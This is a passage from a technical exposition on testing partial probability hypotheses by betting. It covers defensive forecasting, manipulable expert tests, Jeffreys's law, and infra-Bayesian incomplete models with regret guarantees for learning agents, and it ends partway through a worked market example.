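No test supermartingale for the constant-chance hypothesis ever rises, so a definition of randomness based on these supermartingales would count every sequence as random for that hypothesis. Bienvenu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011), ask instead whether a sequence is random for at least one distribution in the set.

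One way to measure this is to take the smallest value of a universal test across all the members, much as Sceptic reports the smallest capital across many games. For the constant-chance hypothesis, one can also use e-variables for the whole set. According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), the two methods give essentially the same test.

No sequence is random for two different constant chances, because its share of 1s can converge to only one number. A sequence is therefore random for the chance 0.3 exactly when it is random for some constant chance and its share of 1s converges to 0.3. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that randomness splits into two such conditions for any set of probability hypotheses whose members can be effectively told apart.

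Their theory requires the set to be effectively compact. For sets of distributions over binary sequences, this means that a program can eventually recognise any distribution outside the set. A and B qualify, but the hypothesis that exactly one 1 will appear does not, because its set of distributions is not closed. A sequence passes every test of B exactly when all its pairs match, since each such sequence has probability 1 under some distribution in B.

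### Lost probability as ignorance

The universal mixture *M* is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next term being 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter consider two ways to interpret the shortfall in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It might be the chance that the observations end, which for an agent would be something like death. Or it might represent ignorance, in which case the semimeasure stands for a credal set called the core, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

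For instance, if a semimeasure gives the next outcome a probability of 0.5 of being 0 and 0.3 of being 1, the core allows any probability of a 1 from 0.3 to 0.5. Hypothesis C has the same form on a single round, with 0.1 for each of the three outcomes and 0.7 left open. Over several rounds, though, the core of the semimeasure that gives every record of *n* rounds a probability of 0.1ⁿ is larger than C. It allows a first outcome of 0 with probability 0.8 and then a second 0 with probability 0.0125, because the product is 0.01, the minimum for a record of two rounds. C requires a probability of at least 0.1 on the second round too.

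Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the lost probability matches a chance of death, and find that the credal reading can be easier to compute with. Although they aim to decide how an agent should value its prospects, not to test hypotheses, the universal predictor is a partial hypothesis on their reading. If a computable distribution governs the observations, the predictor's range for the chance of the next term shrinks to a single number with probability one. But Lattimore and Hutter's proof shows that, for every universal mixture, there is a random sequence for the fair coin on which the range is wider than some fixed amount infinitely often.

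## Forecasters who pass tests without knowledge

A forecaster can pass some tests without knowing anything about the next outcome. One such test compares only the average forecast with the share of 1s among the outcomes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a rule that passes this test on every possible sequence. The rule forecasts 0 on the first round and then repeats the last outcome. Its forecasts are the outcomes delayed by one round, so after *T* rounds the average forecast is within 1/*T* of the share of 1s. If the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, the rule still passes, even though it forecasts with complete certainty and is wrong on every round after the first.

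A Sceptic who bets would catch this forecaster immediately, because one wrong forecast made with certainty lets the Sceptic win any amount. But a more careful forecaster can pass a large class of betting tests too.

### Defensive forecasting

In the usual testing protocol, Sceptic chooses a bet after hearing the forecast. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, let Forecaster learn Sceptic's plan first. At the start of each round, Sceptic announces a function *S*(*p*), the number of tickets on 1 that Sceptic will buy if the forecast is *p*. A negative number means Sceptic sells. Forecaster then announces *p*, Reality announces the outcome *y*, and Sceptic's capital changes by *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*).

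If *S* is continuous, some forecast prevents Sceptic from gaining, whatever the outcome. There are three cases:

- If *S*(*p*) = 0 for some *p*, Forecaster announces that *p*, and Sceptic buys and sells nothing.
- If *S* is positive everywhere, Forecaster announces 1. Sceptic then pays 1 unit for each ticket, which is the most a ticket can pay.
- If *S* is negative everywhere, Forecaster announces 0. Sceptic then sells tickets for nothing and may have to pay out on them.

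These cases cover every possibility because, by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another is zero somewhere in between. If Forecaster follows this rule in every round, Sceptic's capital never rises, even if Reality hears each forecast before choosing the outcome.

For example, suppose that the outcome was 1 after a forecast of 0.3 and 0 after a forecast of 0.6. The first forecast was 0.7 too low and the second was 0.6 too high. Sceptic suspects that similar forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and so plans to buy 0.7 × (1 − |*p* − 0.3|) tickets and sell 0.6 × (1 − |*p* − 0.6|) when the next forecast is *p*.

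| Forecast | Tickets bought, minus tickets sold | Sceptic's gain if the outcome is 1 | Sceptic's gain if the outcome is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.196 | −0.084 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| 0.515 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.044 | 0.066 |

Between 0.3 and 0.6 the difference is 0.67 − 1.3*p*, which is zero at about 0.515, so Forecaster announces 0.515. This number depends only on past errors and on Sceptic's plan.

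Defensive forecasts can still be useful. Vovk and colleagues tried a smoother version of this bet on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin. The forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance that the next toss is a one from the share of ones so far. When they added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, the defensive forecasts fell quickly after the first change and rose again after the second, but paused around 0.5 on the way up.

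The quality of the forecasts depends on the bets that Forecaster has to survive. If Sceptic only bets that the forecasts are too low, Forecaster can announce 1 on every round. A more demanding Sceptic checks calibration, which requires, for example, that about 30% of the rounds with a forecast near 0.3 produce a 1. Vovk and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may be ignoring useful information, and they suggest letting the bets depend on that information as well.

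### Continuity and randomized forecasts

The proof fails if Sceptic's plan has a jump. Suppose Sceptic buys one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise, so that no forecast makes the number of tickets zero. If Reality produces a 1 after every forecast below 0.5 and a 0 after every other forecast, Sceptic gains at least 0.5 on each round. Dawid used this kind of strategy for Reality to show that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence.

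Vovk and colleagues reply that defensive forecasts would converge to 0.5 against such a Reality. An observer who can measure forecasts only to finite precision would eventually be unable to tell which were below 0.5, and so could not detect the failure.

Forecaster can also deal with the jump by picking the forecast at random after Reality has chosen an outcome. Suppose the forecast is 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability. Whichever outcome Reality has chosen, Sceptic gains 0.501 half the time and loses 0.499 half the time, so the average gain is only 0.001.

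Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proves that this works for any jumps, with as little randomness in the forecasts as Forecaster likes. Sceptic can then grow rich only if Forecaster could also grow rich by betting against the random number generator, which would show that the generator was faulty. But the average gain of 0.001 would add up over many rounds if the distance between the two forecasts stayed the same. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, shows that the forecasts have to become more and more precise. If Forecaster rounds them to a fixed number of digits, some test defeats the method.

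Vovk credits the continuous result to Levin, who stated it in 1976 in terms of tests of randomness. *Predictions as statements and decisions* extends it beyond binary outcomes.

### Experts who choose a theory by lottery

Economists have found the same weakness in tests where an expert, Bob, must announce a complete hypothesis before any data arrive and may not revise it. Bob knows the rule that the tester, Alice, uses to decide which records count against each hypothesis. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni 2008) begins with a ball drawn from an urn that may contain *n* colours. Alice follows Popper and demands a hypothesis that the draw could contradict, so Bob has to declare at least one colour impossible. If he picks one colour at random, he is wrong with probability only 1/*n*, whatever colour is drawn.

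With a long record, Bob can make the probability of failure as small as he likes. Suppose the outcomes are bits, and he divides the rounds into blocks of length 10, 11, 12 and so on. For each block he draws a string of bits at random and predicts that it will not occur there. His hypothesis can always be contradicted, since after any history it rules out some continuation. Yet for every sequence of outcomes, the probability that at least one block matches its string is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + … = 1/512.

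Olszewski and Sandroni describe Cournot's principle as an adaptation of Popper's criterion to probabilities. In general, the principle has the same weakness as the criterion. Suppose Alice's test accepts the true distribution with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever distribution is true, and a finite record is always enough to show that a hypothesis has passed. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, prove that for any δ > 0 Bob can use a lottery to choose a hypothesis that will pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever sequence occurs.

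Their argument treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature. If Nature had to reveal its distribution first, Bob would announce that distribution and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. By a minimax theorem, Bob can do almost as well when he moves first, if he can randomize.

A test with a fixed deadline always meets the condition, because its verdict depends only on a finite record. Suppose Alice commits to a betting strategy for 1,000 rounds and will reject Bob's hypothesis if her capital reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, a true hypothesis survives with probability at least 99%. Even if Bob knows nothing, he can therefore choose his hypothesis by a lottery that survives with probability as close to 99% as he likes, whatever the record. The lottery may be hard to compute, though. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra that is computationally demanding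 to manipulate.

The same result holds without a deadline if the test obeys Dawid's prequential principle. Such a test evaluates a hypothesis using only the forecasts it gave along the actual record. Olszewski and Sandroni trace this result to several papers, the earliest by Sandroni in 2003.

### Tests that escape

In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni use Popper's swans to build a test that Bob cannot manipulate. For each hypothesis, Alice finds a number *m* such that the hypothesis gives a probability of at most 1% that the record begins with at least *m* white swans and then a swan of another colour appears. She rejects the hypothesis if this happens. If the hypothesis gives each swan an independent 1/2 chance of being white, *m* is 7. If the chance is 0.99, *m* is 459.

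This is a test event in Cournot's sense, so a true hypothesis rarely fails. But whatever lottery Bob uses, some number *M* is at least as large as *m* for almost every hypothesis he might draw. If the first swan of another colour appears after *M* white ones, Bob almost certainly fails. The minimax argument does not apply because no finite record of only white swans decides the result of the test. The test is also not prequential, because *m* depends on forecasts for runs of white swans that may never happen.

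Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that refutation is a better guide for research than verification. They prove, under a continuity condition, that a contract cannot both attract informed experts and deter ignorant ones if it only rewards agreement with the data. A contract that penalizes experts for failing the swan test can do both, if ignorant experts judge the contract by its worst case.

An ignorant Bob fails the swan test only on a few special records. *A nonmanipulable test* constructs a broader test that any lottery fails with certainty on all sequences outside a meagre set. But a meagre set can have a high probability, and the paper does not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail. It also notes that if a test rarely rejects the truth, then for any finite list of distributions, Bob can be nearly certain of passing, whichever distribution on the list governs the outcomes.

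Alice can also restrict the hypotheses that Bob may announce. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) finds that, with this restriction, a test can distinguish informed experts from ignorant ones given infinite data, but not given any finite amount.

### Why a fixed theory is less exposed

A defensive forecaster passes tests by adjusting each forecast so that Sceptic's bet cannot win. A theory with fixed chances cannot be adjusted this way. Vovk gives the example of inherited red–green colour blindness. If the father is unaffected and the mother is a carrier, the theory gives a son a 1/2 chance of being affected, whatever happened in earlier births. If the true rate were 0.6, Sceptic would eventually grow rich by betting on 0.6. The theory's survival is therefore evidence against such a discrepancy.

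Vovk thinks probabilities from clearly stated, published theories come close to being objective once the theories have survived serious attempts to refute them. He knows of no person or group whose own forecasts are that close to objective, since the quality of the forecasts could drop suddenly.

Bob's hypothesis is also fixed once he announces it, but he chose it to pass a particular test. Alice can try other bets. If Bob treats the outcomes as fair tosses except for his forbidden strings, and 60% of the outcomes are 1s, a bettor who expected this will refute him. As Olszewski and Sandroni note, no lottery can manipulate every prequential test at once.

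Hypotheses A, B and C are likewise fixed before the bets begin, so it is some evidence for them if they survive varied tests that nobody took into account when choosing them. That reasoning does not apply to a forecaster such as Kosoy's, which uses the idea behind defensive forecasting to combine incomplete models.

### Jeffreys's law

Sceptic can learn more by testing two forecasters together. Suppose one announces a 0.4 chance of a 1 on every round and the other announces 0.6. Sceptic starts with 1 unit against each and bets against both as if the chance were 0.5. A 1 multiplies the capital against the 0.4 forecaster by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and the capital against the 0.6 forecaster by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833. A 0 swaps these factors. Either way, the product of the two capitals grows by about 4.2% each round. After 226 rounds it exceeds 10,000, so at least one of the capitals is above 100, whatever the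 outcomes were.

Vovk proves the general result for a finite number of possible outcomes and forecasts that give each of them a positive probability. If the forecasts for a round are *P* and *Q*, their closeness is the Hellinger integral

*H*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ √(*P*(*y*)*Q*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *y*. It equals 1 if the forecasts are the same and is smaller otherwise. Against both forecasters, Sceptic bets on a rival whose probabilities are proportional to √(*P*(*y*)*Q*(*y*)). This multiplies the product of the capitals by 1/*H*² on every round. If both capitals stay below 100, the forecasts can differ by 0.2 or more on at most 225 rounds, however long the game lasts.

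Dawid named this result Jeffreys's law in 1984 after a remark by Harold Jeffreys, though he admitted that his reading of the remark was distorted. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2024) proves a version for forecasters who repeatedly announce a distribution over the entire future. Either Sceptic becomes infinitely rich against at least one of them, or the total variation distance between their forecasts tends to zero. Unlike the version for single rounds, this one gives no bound for a finite record.

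Agreement between two forecasters who have passed their tests does not prove that either knows anything. A forecaster who hears the other's forecast first can copy it. This is another instance of defensive forecasting, because Sceptic has nothing to bet on when the two forecasts are the same.

### Partial hypotheses need only be compatible

Two partial hypotheses can both survive testing without their upper and lower expectations converging. Under A, the chance of a 1 is at most 0.4 on every round, while under a second hypothesis it is at least 0.3 on every round. If the outcomes are independent and the chance is always 0.35, both hypotheses are true. By Ville's inequality, Sceptic's capital against each of them then reaches 100 with probability at most 1%, so both survive forever with probability at least 98%. On every round, a ticket on 1 still has an upper expectation of 0.4 under A and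 1 under the second hypothesis, and lower expectations of 0 and 0.3 respectively.

A weaker form of the law still holds. On each round, Sceptic can take the closest pair of permitted distributions, one from each hypothesis, and bet as if two forecasters had announced them. These bets are legitimate if the two sets for the round are closed and convex. If another member of either set gave Sceptic an expected profit, moving slightly towards that member would produce an even closer pair, which is impossible. Sceptic does not bet when the sets overlap, because the closest distributions are then identical. Otherwise, the product of the two capitals grows.

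The closest probabilities allowed by A and by the hypothesis that the chance is at least 0.6 are 0.4 and 0.6. Sceptic can therefore make the same bets as against the two forecasters and refute at least one of the hypotheses at level 100 within 226 rounds.

Some hypotheses conflict only after certain histories. A and B conflict whenever a pair begins with a 1, because B then requires a second 1. Sceptic can wait for these rounds and bet everything against A that the second bit will be 1. Each pair 11 then multiplies the capital by 2.5, so five such pairs raise it from 1 to about 98. If a sixth pair begins with a 1, the next bit either raises the capital against A to 244 or contradicts B.

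## When an incomplete model counts as true in infra-Bayesian theory

A betting test shows whether a record counts against a partial hypothesis, but not what it means for the hypothesis to be true or what a learner gains from having a true one. Infra-Bayesian theory, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, addresses both questions for learners that cannot describe their surroundings completely.

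### A learner smaller than its world

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over complete hypotheses. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the prior gives the true distribution positive weight. Otherwise the prior is misspecified, and nothing guarantees convergence.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates this with Laplace's rule, which assumes that a coin has a constant but unknown chance of heads. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the forecasts settle at 1/2, which is wrong but a reasonable approximation. If the coin instead lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, then at the end of each long run the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to that run's outcome. The next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other outcome.

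Misspecification is hard to avoid in the physical world, because a learner's hypotheses have to be simpler than the learner. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Kosoy described such a learner as too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. A world that contains the learner doesn't fit either. Kosoy and Pathak describe a similar problem for two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and then at least one player's assumption is false.

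A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning does not always require simulating the hypotheses. Suppose a learner must find out whether an unknown function returns the size of a network's largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group of mutually unconnected points. Both are hard to compute for large networks, but a learner who can choose the input can submit a network with every possible connection, for which the first size is the total number of points and the second is 1. The reply was that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that no class of hypotheses that people could specify and a learner could learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it is a judgement about plausibility and not a theorem.

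A world that is too complex for any of the learner's complete hypotheses can still have a true coarse description. In Gelb's sequence of doubling runs, the outcome changes only on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It is therefore true that each outcome repeats the previous one, except possibly on rounds whose number is a power of two. This partial hypothesis would remain true even if a process too complicated for the learner to model decided the outcomes on the exceptional rounds. A learner who knew only this hypothesis could predict all but 10 of the first 1,000 outcomes.

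### The two truth conditions

For a learner that only observes, Kosoy defines an incomplete model as a convex set *M* of distributions over infinite sequences. The model is true if the distribution *μ* that generates the observations belongs to *M*. Kosoy calls this setting "partially realizable" because the world has to satisfy some model on the learner's list but is otherwise unconstrained.

We can imagine an adversary who chooses *μ* from *M* and may react to the forecaster's forecasts. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the history determines every forecast. The adversary's reactions then amount to a rule that gives the chances of the next outcome after each history, and such a rule defines a distribution. For example, Hypothesis B is true of an adversary who sets the first bit of each pair to whichever value the forecaster considered less likely, and then repeats it.

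For an agent that acts, Appel and Kosoy define a model *M* that assigns a credal set *M*(*a*) to each action *a*. An environment *θ* is consistent with *M* if

*θ*(*h*)(*a*) ∈ *M*(*a*) for every history *h* and every action *a*,

where *θ*(*h*)(*a*) is the distribution of the next observation if the agent takes action *a* after history *h*. The model is true if the real environment is consistent with it.

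The set *M*(*a*) stays the same, but nature, the imaginary player who selects distributions from it, may vary its choice. Suppose the model is that pressing a button pays 1 unit with a chance between 0.3 and 0.9. A machine whose chance is 0.9 for the first hundred presses and 0.3 afterwards fits this model. If the chance drops to 0.2 after even one possible history, the model is false, however unlikely that history is. The condition also applies to actions the agent never takes.

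If there is only one action, Appel and Kosoy's condition restricts each round separately, as A and C do. Kosoy's earlier condition is more flexible because a set of distributions over whole sequences can also restrict how rounds relate to one another. Appel and Kosoy regain part of this flexibility by treating an episode as one round. The action is then the agent's policy for the episode, and the observation is everything that happens during it.

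Kosoy has also related the theory to frequentism. If probabilities are limits of frequencies, they are undefined when the frequencies do not converge. Kosoy suggests replacing the limit with the convex hull of all the limit points, the values to which the frequency keeps returning. In the sequence of doubling runs, the share of heads keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the convex hull is the interval from 1/3 to 2/3.

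This gives a reason to use sets of probabilities, but it does not supply a third truth condition. The model that the chance of heads is between 1/3 and 2/3 on every round is false of the doubling runs, because the pattern fixes every outcome. A Sceptic who knows the pattern can multiply the capital by 1.5 on each round. A claim about only the limit points of the share of heads would be true, but its set of distributions is not closed. Any finite record can continue so as to have the right limit points, so the set's closure contains every distribution.

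### Causal laws

Gelb's exposition describes an agent that interacts with the world forever. The agent's hypotheses are causal laws, which assign each policy a credal set of distributions over infinite histories. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* explains that some set of environments must generate each law. Under a given policy, each of these environments produces one distribution over histories, and the law assigns the policy the smallest credal set that contains all of these distributions, along with their mixtures and limits. The natural condition for a law to be true is that, for every policy, the real environment produces a distribution in the assigned set.

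What a law allows depends on the environments that generate it. Suppose there are only two, one in which a button always pays and one in which it never pays. Under a policy that always presses the button, the law allows a lottery, held once at the start, that decides whether every press pays or none does. It does not allow a machine that tosses a coin at every press, because some presses would then pay and others would not. To allow this machine, the generating set must also include environments in which the outcome can change from press to press.

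Appel and Kosoy take the more permissive approach, modeling an episode by including every environment that selects a permitted distribution at each step. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb calls such a selection rule a copolicy because it plays the same role for nature as a policy does for the agent.

The theory also includes hypotheses more general than credal sets. In the 2021 interview, Kosoy explained that this is because an agent that updates every distribution in a set separately can later make choices that conflict with the plan it made at the start. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes one generalization, which adds an offset to the probabilities.

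Another, which Gelb describes, uses fuzzy sets, in which distributions have degrees of membership. A fuzzy set is a closed, convex collection of contributions, which are like distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. If a contribution is in the collection, so is every smaller one. A distribution's degree is the largest factor, from 0 to 1, by which we can multiply all its probabilities and get a contribution in the collection. To turn a credal set into a fuzzy set, we add every contribution that is no larger than one of its members. For one round of hypothesis A, a fair coin then has degree 0.8, because multiplying its two probabilities by 0.8 gives 0.4 each, which is within the permitted 0.4 for a 1 and 0.6 for a 0. Only distributions that satisfy A have degree 1, so in this case the real distribution is a full member exactly when A is true.

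### Several true models at once

Any model that contains all the distributions of a true model is also true. The model that allows every distribution is therefore true of every world, though it predicts nothing. A learner benefits most from true models that rule out many distributions.

If two models are true, the real distribution belongs to both, so their intersection is also true and at least as informative as either.

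Weakening a model can make it easier to learn without losing the information that matters for decisions. Appel and Kosoy study agents that move between states and collect rewards, where a model gives a set of distributions for the next state and reward. They replace each model with a weaker surrogate. For each state and stage of the episode, the surrogate has one recommended action and a lower bound, if the agent takes that action, on the expected sum of the immediate reward and a number attached to the next state. It places no constraints on the outcomes of other actions. The surrogate is true whenever the original model is, and an agent that does well by the surrogate's standard also does well by the original's.

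### Forecasts that converge to every true model

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that taking any average over an incomplete model's distributions leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees hold only for environments that match the prior.

Averaging over hypothesis B can mislead the learner. Suppose the learner averages so that the first bit of each pair is a fair toss and the second always matches it. Under a rival hypothesis, the actual first bit has a probability of 0.9 each time, but the second bit matches it with a probability of only 0.8. If every pair matches, each observed pair has a probability of 0.5 under the averaged hypothesis and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the rival. After 20 pairs, the odds have moved towards the rival by a factor of about 1,500. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the learner now expects a match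 with a probability of only about 0.8, although B is true and every pair has matched. The averaged hypothesis loses because it predicts the first bits badly, even though B places no constraint on them.

Kosoy's main theorem shows that a forecaster can avoid this failure. For any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecasting rule whose forecasts converge with probability one to any model *M* on the list that is true. After each history the forecaster announces a distribution over the whole future, and the distance between this distribution and the set of continuations that *M* permits tends to zero. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, this set consists of every distribution in *M* that gives the history a positive probability, conditioned on the history, together with all limits of these conditional distributions.

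If A is on the list and true, the forecast probability of a 1 eventually stays below any given level above 0.4. If B is on the list and every pair matches, the forecast probability that the next pair matches tends to 1, and so does the forecast probability of a match any fixed number of pairs ahead. If several models on the list are true, the forecasts converge to all of them.

The proof extends defensive forecasting. Kosoy also credits logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Gamblers bet against the forecaster, who sets the prices.

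1. A gambler chooses a payoff that depends on the future and pays its expected value under the forecast. The choice may depend on the forecast, but only continuously.
2. For any such plan, some forecast prevents the gambler from gaining. This forecast gives probability only to futures in which the payoff is as large as possible, so the price equals the maximum payoff. Because the payoff depends on the forecast, Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable forecast exists. For a single bit, this gives the three cases described earlier for defensive forecasting.
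3. The forecaster combines countably many gamblers into one. Each gambler is split into copies with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the weights on the copies ensure that they can lose at most about 2.7 units in total. Since the combined gambler never gains, no individual gambler can win an unlimited amount unless it also risks unlimited debt.
4. Each model on the list has its own gamblers, who bet when the forecast is too far from the model. Because the model is convex, a separation theorem supplies a payoff whose expected value is higher under every distribution the model permits than under the forecast.
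5. If the model is true, each of these bets has an expected profit of at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. Endless betting would then produce unlimited profit with probability one, which step 3 rules out. The forecasts must therefore converge to the model.

For example, if the forecast chance of a 1 is 0.6, a gambler for A sells tickets on 1 at that price. Each ticket loses 0.4 if the outcome is 1 and gains 0.6 otherwise, so if A is true the expected profit is at least 0.2. A gambler for B bets only on second bits, so unpredictable first bits don't affect its profit. Bets on the distant future take a long time to settle, so each gambler waits until the earlier bets are nearly settled before making another.

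Sceptic tests A by betting at the prices A implies, whereas a gambler for A assumes that A is true and bets at the forecaster's prices. The gambler's profit is therefore evidence against the forecasts, not against A.

The theorem's guarantee depends on which models are on the list. Suppose the list contains only the model that the coin has a constant chance, plus the mixtures this requires. After 50 ones and 50 zeros, the model still permits a chance of 0.99, so the theorem does not restrict the forecast for the next toss. If the list also includes a model for each interval with rational endpoints, the forecasts converge to the true chance, because the models for arbitrarily narrow intervals around it are true.

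The theorem also has limits that no choice of list removes. It gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not consider how hard the forecasts are to compute. The distance in the theorem gives less weight to later differences. In Kosoy's treatment of B, the weight halves each round, so the forecasts may converge even if they always leave a small chance of a mismatch in each future pair. Such forecasts give probability zero to all future pairs matching. The corresponding Bayesian theorem uses total variation distance, under which such forecasts would not converge.

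### What a true model guarantees to an agent

An agent can be misled by forecasts that agree with a true model. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, a true model puts the reward from an action at 0.7 or more, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the forecast stays at 0.9. The forecast satisfies the model but is too high every time. The model guarantees only an expected reward of at least 0.7.

Appel and Kosoy therefore evaluate an action by its worst-case value, the lowest expected reward under any distribution in *M*(*a*). The value of the model is the worst-case value of its best action. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5 and, according to the model, a risky action has an expected reward between 0.3 and 0.9. The worst-case values are 0.5 and 0.3, so the value of the model is 0.5. An agent who knows only that the model is true can guarantee a reward of 0.5 by always choosing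 the safe action.

Gelb uses a game against Omega, an opponent who is good at predicting other players, to show why an agent might want such a guarantee. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, whose four possible combinations of answers each have probability 1/4. The player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his choice of answer is unrelated to the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His expected payoff is actually $1.10 × 1/4 − $1 × 3/4 = −$0.475.

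Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a model that leaves open how Omega chooses the question. The model is true because it allows Omega's actual method. The worst-case value of betting is negative and that of refusing is zero, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss, but according to Gelb he would have to assume an odd causal connection between his answers and the truth. If Omega instead chose the question by tossing a coin, Ingrid would give up an expected 5 cents per round by refusing.

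Regret is the standard for judging an agent that has to learn which models are true. Over *T* rounds, the regret against a model is *T* times the model's value minus the agent's expected total reward, in whichever environment consistent with the model makes this difference largest. In the example of the safe and risky actions, always choosing the safe action gives zero regret, even if the risky action would have earned a reward of 0.9 on every round.

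An agent could instead aim to match the best action in hindsight, but this standard can be too demanding. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length. Kosoy and Pathak note that when an agent assumes nothing about the environment and competes with the best policy in a finite list, its regret can grow with the square root of the number of policies. Worst-case value is a lower standard, so agents can learn in more settings.

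An agent with low regret must earn more when a more informative model is true. Suppose the list contains a second true model under which the risky action has an expected reward of at least 0.8. An agent with low regret against every model on the list must then earn an average of about 0.8 or more. As Appel and Kosoy point out, such an agent earns at least about the highest value among the true models. The model that allows everything adds nothing to this guarantee, because its value is only the reward that the agent can secure in any environment.

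The agent does not have to identify the true model to achieve this. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, an adversary fixes a true hypothesis at the start and then chooses a permitted distribution on each round. If the adversary uses only some of the permitted distributions, the learner may never be able to tell the true hypothesis from a narrower one. This does no harm, because the learner does not need to learn about distributions that the adversary never uses.

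Gelb proves a result for countable lists of causal laws. Suppose some series of policies makes the regret against each law tend to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Then any series of policies that minimizes the average regret under a prior with a positive weight on every law does the same. The average regret tends to zero for the first series, so it also does for the minimizing one. Regret is never negative, because Gelb defines it as the worst-case loss of the agent's policy minus that of the best policy. So if a law has a weight of 0.01 and the average regret is 0.0005, the regret against that law is at most 0.05.

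## How learning algorithms discard false models

Kosoy's 2017 forecaster keeps every model on its list forever, and its theorem gives no rate of convergence. Appel and Kosoy's Robust Universal Estimator uses a similar market and has a bound for a finite number of rounds. In both markets, a model's bettor trusts the model and bets against the forecasts, which is the reverse of what Sceptic does. A true model's bettor tends to get richer, but total wealth is fixed, so the forecasts can't stay far from a true model for long.

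### A market with one bettor per model

For a list of *N* models, the market has *N* + 2 bettors, who together own 1 unit.

- Each model has a bettor who starts with 1/(2*N*).
- A pessimistic bettor starts with almost all of the other half and profits when rewards fall short of the forecast.
- A uniform bettor starts with a tiny amount and trusts the uniform distribution. This bettor keeps the market from giving any outcome a probability of zero, which would make the wealth calculation divide by zero.

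The market measures disagreement by squared Hellinger distance, which is 1 minus the Hellinger integral used earlier for Jeffreys's law. The distance from a forecast to a model is the distance to the closest distribution the model permits. Each round has four steps.

1. For each action, the market sets odds *P* on the outcomes by minimizing a wealth-weighted average over the bettors. A model's bettor contributes twice the squared distance from *P* to the model. The pessimist contributes the expected reward under *P*, multiplied by a small number ε.
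2. The learner acts and observes an outcome *y*.
3. The market multiplies the wealth of each model's bettor by √(*Q*(*y*)/*P*(*y*)) + *d*, where *Q* is the closest permitted distribution and *d* is its squared distance from *P*.
4. The market multiplies the pessimist's wealth by 1 + ε × (forecast reward − actual reward).

The bettors' gains and losses cancel exactly, whatever the outcome. At the minimum, the weighted average has a zero rate of change as the odds shift away from any outcome. This rate equals the bettors' combined profit if that outcome occurs, so their combined profit is zero.

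Suppose only two bettors matter and each owns half a unit. One trusts hypothesis A, under which the chance of a 1 is at most 0.4, and the other trusts the model that the chance is at least 0.6. The market then forecasts 0.5. If the outcome is 1, A's bettor loses about 10% of its half unit to the other bettor. They now have about 0.45 and 0.55, and the next forecast is slightly above 0.5.

### One round for hypothesis A

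Now suppose the market gives a 1 the probability 0.6. The closest distribution in A has a chance of 0.4, so the squared distance is

1 − √(0.6 × 0.4) − √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.020.

When the market's probability of a 1 is 0.6, a 1 multiplies the wealth of A's bettor by √(0.4/0.6) + 0.020 ≈ 0.837, and a 0 multiplies it by √(0.6/0.4) + 0.020 ≈ 1.245. The bet is fair at the market's odds, since 0.6 × 0.837 + 0.4 × 1.245 ≈ 1. If A is true, the chance of a 1 is at most 0.4, so the expected factor is at least 0.4 × 0.837 + 0.6 × 1.245 ≈ 1.08, an expected profit of at least 8%.

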